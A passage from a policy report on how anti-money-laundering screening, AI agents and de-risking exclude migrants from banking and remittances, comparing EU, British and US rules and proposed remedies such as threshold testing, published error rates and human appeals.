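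*MortarBench* had models rate their confidence in each transaction they selected, and kept only the selections with the highest rating. This reduced the average gap between English and other personal names from 58 to 33 percentage points, but it also made most models miss more of the transactions they should have found. A bank would have to decide how many extra misses it could accept.

Some actions are much harder to undo than others. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents act on the right person or record, rates reading the wrong record as low risk and closing or cancelling the wrong one as critical. By that standard, an agent could safely look up past payments or ask for a birth date, but a person should decide whether to close an account. A person should probably also decide whether to send a "high risk" label to other banks, because the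 first bank can't be sure it could withdraw the label later.

Current products mostly keep people in charge of the most serious decisions. Rolfe reports in *FIS and Anthropic take aim at banks' AML burden* that human compliance teams will remain responsible for final decisions. Nasdaq Verafin's agents were due to start closing alerts they classify as false without a person, with each bank choosing how much human review to keep. Closing an alert usually helps the customer, unlike closing an account, which can cut her off from services. There is no public evidence that agents are closing accounts on their own, and Huyut notes that EU law will require meaningful human intervention in such decisions from July 2027.

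A person's approval protects the customer only if that person can reach a different conclusion. The bank could have the analyst read the payments and the customer's explanation before seeing the agent's recommendation. It could also track how often analysts overrule the agent, and include some cases with known errors to see whether analysts catch them.

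## Which rules and remedies could reduce wrongful exclusion?

Since 2025, FATF has required countries to encourage lighter checks where risk is low. New laws in Britain and the EU also give customers more notice, more explanation or human review. These rules will probably help most when a bank drops a customer for its own convenience. They help less when software has flagged the customer as suspicious, because many of the exceptions then apply, and they do not make small accounts profitable.

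### What FATF asks of countries and firms

FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) reviews the harm that FATF's own standards might be doing. The synopsis, which is not a formal FATF position, suggests that profitability is the main driver of de-risking and that AML rules are a related factor of unclear size. FATF had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it matches what banks and operators told the World Bank in 2015.

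The review was more critical of how the standards treat low-risk customers. Countries had to require stricter checks where risk was high, but simplified checks were optional where it was low. The simplified checks also came with conditions and warnings that may have discouraged governments and firms from using them. The countries that most needed simplified checks and exemptions were underusing them.

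FATF changed its standards in February 2025 (FATF, 2025). Countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower, and firms must consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. Supervisors must take account of what a firm already does to reduce risk, so that they don't push it into overcompliance. FATF also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defines as matching the level of risk and effectively reducing that risk. The changes should help remittance apps, because dealing with a customer remotely now counts as a possible sign of higher risk only if the firm lacks suitable safeguards.

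FATF then updated its financial inclusion guidance to show countries and firms how to apply the changes. CGAP, a financial inclusion organisation based at the World Bank, found several important improvements in the draft but also had questions about it (*FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance: Progress Made, Questions Remain*, 2025).

The new duty covers lower-risk situations, but some remittances are hard to classify. A cautious bank will treat a $200 transfer to Mogadishu as high-risk because of its destination, even though the small amount suggests low risk. FATF seems to have recognized this problem, since it asked for examples of services that work in conflict zones and other places where risk is not low.

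Critics argue that FATF rewards strictness regardless of what its standards require, and the 2021 review partly supports this. It found that FATF's evaluations of countries did too little to encourage understanding of how financial exclusion affects crime risk. This was clearest in the treatment of charities. Evaluators are supposed to consider whether measures against terrorist financing disrupt charities' lawful work, but most didn't ask whether the measures were proportionate. A country's rating seemed to depend on its record of applying sanctions.

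The grey list adds to this pressure. A listing can reduce payments into a country, and FATF lists countries for weak controls, not for excluding too many people. A government that wants to stay off the list therefore has more reason to avoid lax rules than harsh ones. In October 2024 FATF eased its listing criteria for the least developed countries, which it now considers for listing only if they pose a significant risk. The 2025 changes will matter more if evaluators also start to mark countries down for needless exclusion.

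### Human review in the EU

The European Union's AML Regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, has the most direct rule on automated decisions. Article 76 lets firms use AI systems but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, carry out or refuse a one-off transfer, or increase or reduce checks on a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

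If the hotel cleaner lived in Dublin, this would cover an operator's refusal to send a single transfer to Ghana. It would also cover a decision to move her into a group that gets closer checks, where exclusion often starts. But the list leaves out payments that a bank holds or refuses for an existing customer. It also doesn't define "meaningful", so a supervisor or court will have to decide whether an analyst who approves 200 recommendations an hour is intervening meaningfully.

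EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A vendor's money laundering score might count too.

The Regulation's secrecy rule limits the right to an explanation. Customers can't use Article 76 to get an explanation of a suspicion report, and Article 73 forbids firms from revealing even that they have assessed a payment for suspicion. A bank in Dublin may therefore have to withhold information about the cleaner's three funeral collections that a bank in Chicago could give her.

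Other articles bear on the problems that agents and shared data create:

- **Vendors.** Under Article 18, a bank can't outsource the decision on a customer's risk profile, the decision to accept her, or the approval of the criteria for spotting suspicious payments. It can buy an agent that gathers evidence, but it stays fully liable for the result.
- **Other banks' suspicions.** Article 75 lets firms share information in partnerships that supervisors have checked beforehand. A bank may not drop a customer because of what another bank has shared unless it has assessed the information itself.
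- **Records.** Article 21 requires a firm to end the relationship if it can't complete its customer checks. It must also record its reasons when it refuses or drops someone on those grounds. Supervisors could use these records to count closures by cause.

The same article requires the EU's new AML authority and its banking authority to issue joint guidelines by July 2027 on basic bank accounts, including for the customers most affected by de-risking.

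### Does the EU AI Act cover AML screening?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on systems in listed "high-risk" uses. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not screening for money laundering, so the Act mostly does not cover such screening.

The law firm William Fry explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AML systems aren't ordinarily on the high-risk list unless their makers also intend them for judging creditworthiness. The draft was open for comment until June 23, 2026. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that AML systems can't use the exception for fraud detection. This doesn't make them high-risk, because the exception only matters for systems that would otherwise be on the list. A bank would probably be covered if it used one model to score both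 loan applicants and possible launderers, but not if it used a separate model for AML.

The amending law postpones the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, even for systems on this list. Another of its changes is more useful for migrants. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, the law extends the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. This basis used to cover only the providers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers the firms that use them, and other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. A bank that wants to compare its false positive rates by ethnic group may therefore have less reason to fear data protection law, though nothing obliges it to make the comparison.

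### Notice and reasons in Britain

*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) require a bank or payment firm that ends an open-ended contract to give the customer 90 days' notice, reasons specific enough to understand the decision, and information on how to complain. The rule covers contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. For older contracts, the minimum notice is still two months, and firms have no general duty to explain.

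The firm need not give any notice if it can't complete its customer checks, if immigration law requires it to close the account, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with serious crime, including money laundering. An earlier draft required the firm to reasonably believe this. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025), the government lowered the standard after the industry objected that it was too hard to meet. An alert that an analyst can't clear could now be enough for the firm to close an account without giving the customer notice or reasons.

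The exceptions do not cover credit risk or reputational risk (DLA Piper, 2025), so a bank that drops a Somali operator on reputational grounds should now have to say so and wait 90 days. Reputation was one of the most common reasons that operators in the 2015 survey heard from their banks. However, a bank can contract out of the rule unless its customer is a consumer, a charity or a very small business. The operators that carry most of a corridor's money are probably too big to be sure of the protection.

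HM Treasury expects the rule to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years. The Treasury put no monetary value on the benefits to customers, and the regulations don't require a review. The rule also doesn't help a customer when an operator refuses her one-off cash transfer, because she has no continuing contract to end.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened British law on automated decisions. It allows software to make most kinds of significant decision alone, as long as the firm tells the person about the decision, lets them respond and gives them a way to have a human review it.

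### The United States

No federal law entitles an ordinary American account holder to a minimum notice period before an account is closed, a reason for the closure or a decision made by a human. If a bank turns someone away because of a report from an account-screening agency, it has to tell them so, and they can dispute errors in the report. The joint statement of September 2026 allows a bank to explain a closure but doesn't require it to.

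Regulators have tried to control bad software through guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions when a bank's model is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, three bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a version that Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026) describes as more flexible. They also withdrew a 2021 statement specifically about AML models (OCC, 2026).

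The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC calls novel and rapidly evolving. So it applies to a conventional model that scores the cleaner's transfers, but not to an agent that reads the resulting alert and recommends what to do about her. The bank still has to run a sound AML programme, whatever tools it uses, but examiners have no common standard for assessing such an agent.

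The table shows how the three systems would treat one customer in four situations.

| Situation | EU, from July 2027 | Britain, newer contracts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank closes her account because it earns too little | Usually two months' notice under payments law | 90 days' notice, with reasons | No federal minimum |
| Software alone closes it over AML risk | Not allowed | Allowed in most cases, but she can ask for human review | No general right to human review |
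| The bank can't complete its identity checks | It must end the relationship and record why | No notice required | The bank's own procedures apply |
| The bank suspects laundering | It can't reveal its assessment | No notice required | It may discuss the payments but not the report |

### Remedies that governments and banks have tried

None of the following remedies appears to have had a published evaluation that compared migrants' access with and without it. The evidence on their results comes mainly from what happened after they were introduced.

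Since 2016, EU law has given every consumer who lives legally in the Union, including asylum seekers, a right to a basic payment account. Banks must still refuse if opening the account would break AML law, and this exception can defeat the right, as it did for the Dutch woman with ties to Panama. The right also covers only consumers, not money transfer operators. Since 2018, EU law has required banks to offer these operators accounts on objective and proportionate terms and to explain any refusal to the regulator. Britain adopted the same rule, but its operators were still losing accounts two years later.

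After Barclays' closures, the British government announced a "safer corridor" pilot in 2013, with help from the World Bank, to make transfers to Somalia easier to check from end to end. The hardest part was identifying recipients, because few people there had official papers. Closer supervision by Somalia's central bank since then did not keep British banks in the corridor, which suggests that better checks in Somalia were not enough on their own. Judging the pilot fairly would require knowing how many banks would have left without it.

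Public support for Pacific banking is the remedy that deals most directly with low profits. In 2025 the Australian government agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of ANZ's business in the Pacific, and the bank promised to stay in nine countries for ten years. The World Bank has a $68 million project for eight Pacific countries that includes a fallback for any that loses its last correspondent bank. Both are too recent to have shown results. They should keep countries connected, but a bank that stays can still refuse to serve remittance operators. KlickEx, for example, lost its accounts while the islands still had banks.

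Many countries allow simplified checks for small transfers, but the details of the rules can exclude remittances. India, for example, has basic accounts that can't receive money from abroad. Under the EU's new Regulation, full customer checks on one-off transfers start at €1,000, so a €200 transfer doesn't require them unless it is linked to others or looks suspicious. But someone who sends money every payday may count as a regular customer and get the full checks anyway.

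Simplified checks also make false name matches harder to clear, because the operator collects less information. An operator that stops asking for birth dates to make registration easier may have to hold more transfers later. It would do better to drop proof of address, which is of little use in distinguishing two people abroad with the same name, and keep asking for the recipient's date of birth.

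With shared customer verification, several banks rely on one central check, so a migrant needs to prove her identity only once and each bank pays less. Singapore's central bank worked on such a service with several large banks, but shelved it in 2018 because it would have cost too much. A shared service might do better where a digital identity system already exists. It would still mainly help banks verify senders, but many false matches concern recipients in another country.

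### Proving identity once after a false match

Suppose the man in Minneapolis sends money to his brother Abdi Hassan Ali every month from one bank account to another, and three banks on the route screen the names. If none of them records that the brother isn't the listed Abdi Hussein Ali, the payments could trigger 36 alerts a year. If each bank records it, there would be three alerts in the first year and perhaps none after that. If the banks can pass this information along with the payment, there would be one.

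Airline passengers who are repeatedly mistaken for someone on a watchlist during US screening can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for a redress number, which they give when they book a flight. No equivalent seems to exist for payments.

If banks keep a record of the recipients they have cleared, a criminal could use a cleared identity, or one analyst's mistake could let a listed person through for years. Banks can limit both risks by recording only that a recipient with a particular birth date and account is not a particular entry on the sanctions list. The clearance would lapse if any of those details changed, and it would not stop an alert against a different entry. Sharing clearances between banks is harder, because a bank that relies on another's mistake can still be fined. Sanctions authorities could solve that by running a shared register themselves, though families would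 then have to trust a government with details of their relatives.

### Testing before a threshold changes

A bank can find out whom a new setting will stop before it switches it on, by running old transfers through it. Suppose a bank tries a lower name-matching threshold on last month's 100,000 transfers, of which 10,000 went to Somalia. The new setting stops 1,200 more transfers, and 900 of these were going to Somalia. That is 9 percent of all transfers to Somalia, compared with about 0.3 percent of the rest. (The figures are invented.)

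The bank also needs to know what it would gain from the new setting. It could test 500 listed names in realistic variant spellings and count how many more the new setting catches than the current one. A gain of 40 would make the change worth considering, but if the gain is only two, it would be better to add those two spellings to a dictionary.

Testing a new screening threshold on past transfers before adopting it is the cheapest of the proposed safeguards, because the bank already has the transfers and the software. The strongest objection is that testing could delay the response to new sanctions, which can take effect on the day a government announces them. But a bank can add names to a sanctions list without changing the threshold, and in an emergency it could change the threshold first and test it within a week.

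### Publishing error rates

If firms published the share of lawful transfers they wrongly stop, by corridor and by nationality, migrants could compare operators and supervisors could see which firms needed attention. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen transfers from each of five groups would cost $125,000 at the hypothetical price of $25 a review used earlier. A large bank can afford that every year, but a small Somali operator can't. Its supervisor could offer a test shared among small operators, or ask for figures only from firms above a certain size.

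Publishing a bank's error rate for a whole remittance corridor would reveal very little to criminals, though banks may object that it would help them. If a bank reports that it wrongly stops 6 percent of lawful transfers to Ghana, a launderer still doesn't know which rule stopped them or how to avoid it. He can learn more by sending a few small payments and seeing which ones arrive. Banks would have a much stronger case against publishing the screening rules and thresholds themselves, but measuring errors doesn't require publishing those.

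A greater danger is that firms will lower their false positive rates without helping anyone. An operator could lower its rate for Somalia, for example, by refusing to register the customers who look riskiest, so that they never send a transfer. The published figures would therefore also need to include refusals and account closures.

### Appeal to a person

Suspicious activity reports are kept secret because a launderer who learned of one could move money or destroy evidence, but this secrecy is the main obstacle to an effective appeal.

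The bank can still hear an appeal about the facts. It could ask the cleaner what the three transfers were for, read the pastor's letter, and decide again without confirming or denying that a report exists. Someone who did not make the first decision should review the appeal and have the power to reopen the account. The bank could offer the same appeal to everyone whose account it closes, so that the offer doesn't reveal whether a report exists.

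When customers can't see the evidence, someone independent has to review it for them. The EU's secrecy rule has an exception for supervisors, so a supervisor could check a sample of rejected appeals each year. This would not help every customer, but banks would have a reason to read supporting documents, such as a letter from a customer's pastor, if they knew a supervisor might check their files.

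Appeals also cost money. If a bank has to spend $100 hearing each one, it may become less willing to accept customers who seem likely to appeal. Banks could cover some of this cost with savings from cheaper investigation by agents, and from a rule that lets them settle simple identity questions by text message before closing an account.

### Protecting banks that follow a sound process

The law protects a bank that reports a customer but usually gives little protection to one that keeps her. Under Article 72 of the EU Regulation, a bank that reports in good faith isn't liable even if no crime took place, and American law has a similar protection. A bank that checks a customer carefully, keeps her and turns out to be wrong has to rely on its examiner being reasonable. The one exception in the United States is that, since 2021, a bank has had legal protection if it keeps an account open at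 law enforcement's written request, usually so that investigators can watch the account.

A wider protection could cover any bank that had tested its software, answered its alerts on time and recorded why it kept the customer. One objection is that a bank like Westpac would use its paperwork to avoid blame, so the protection should depend on test results and end when the bank ignores specific warnings, such as repeated fraud complaints about one agent. Extending the protection to sanctions would also be hard, because fines for honest mistakes there are meant to make firms careful.

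Such a protection would probably save fewer accounts than its supporters hope. In the earlier example, the cleaner's account lost the bank money even with no risk of a penalty, so the bank would keep her only if reviews also became cheaper or less frequent. The operator's bank mainly feared losing its correspondent in New York, which answers to American regulators and isn't bound by a promise from the bank's own supervisor. The operator's bank would change its decision only if supervisors at both ends of the corridor accepted the same evidence that the operator's checks work.
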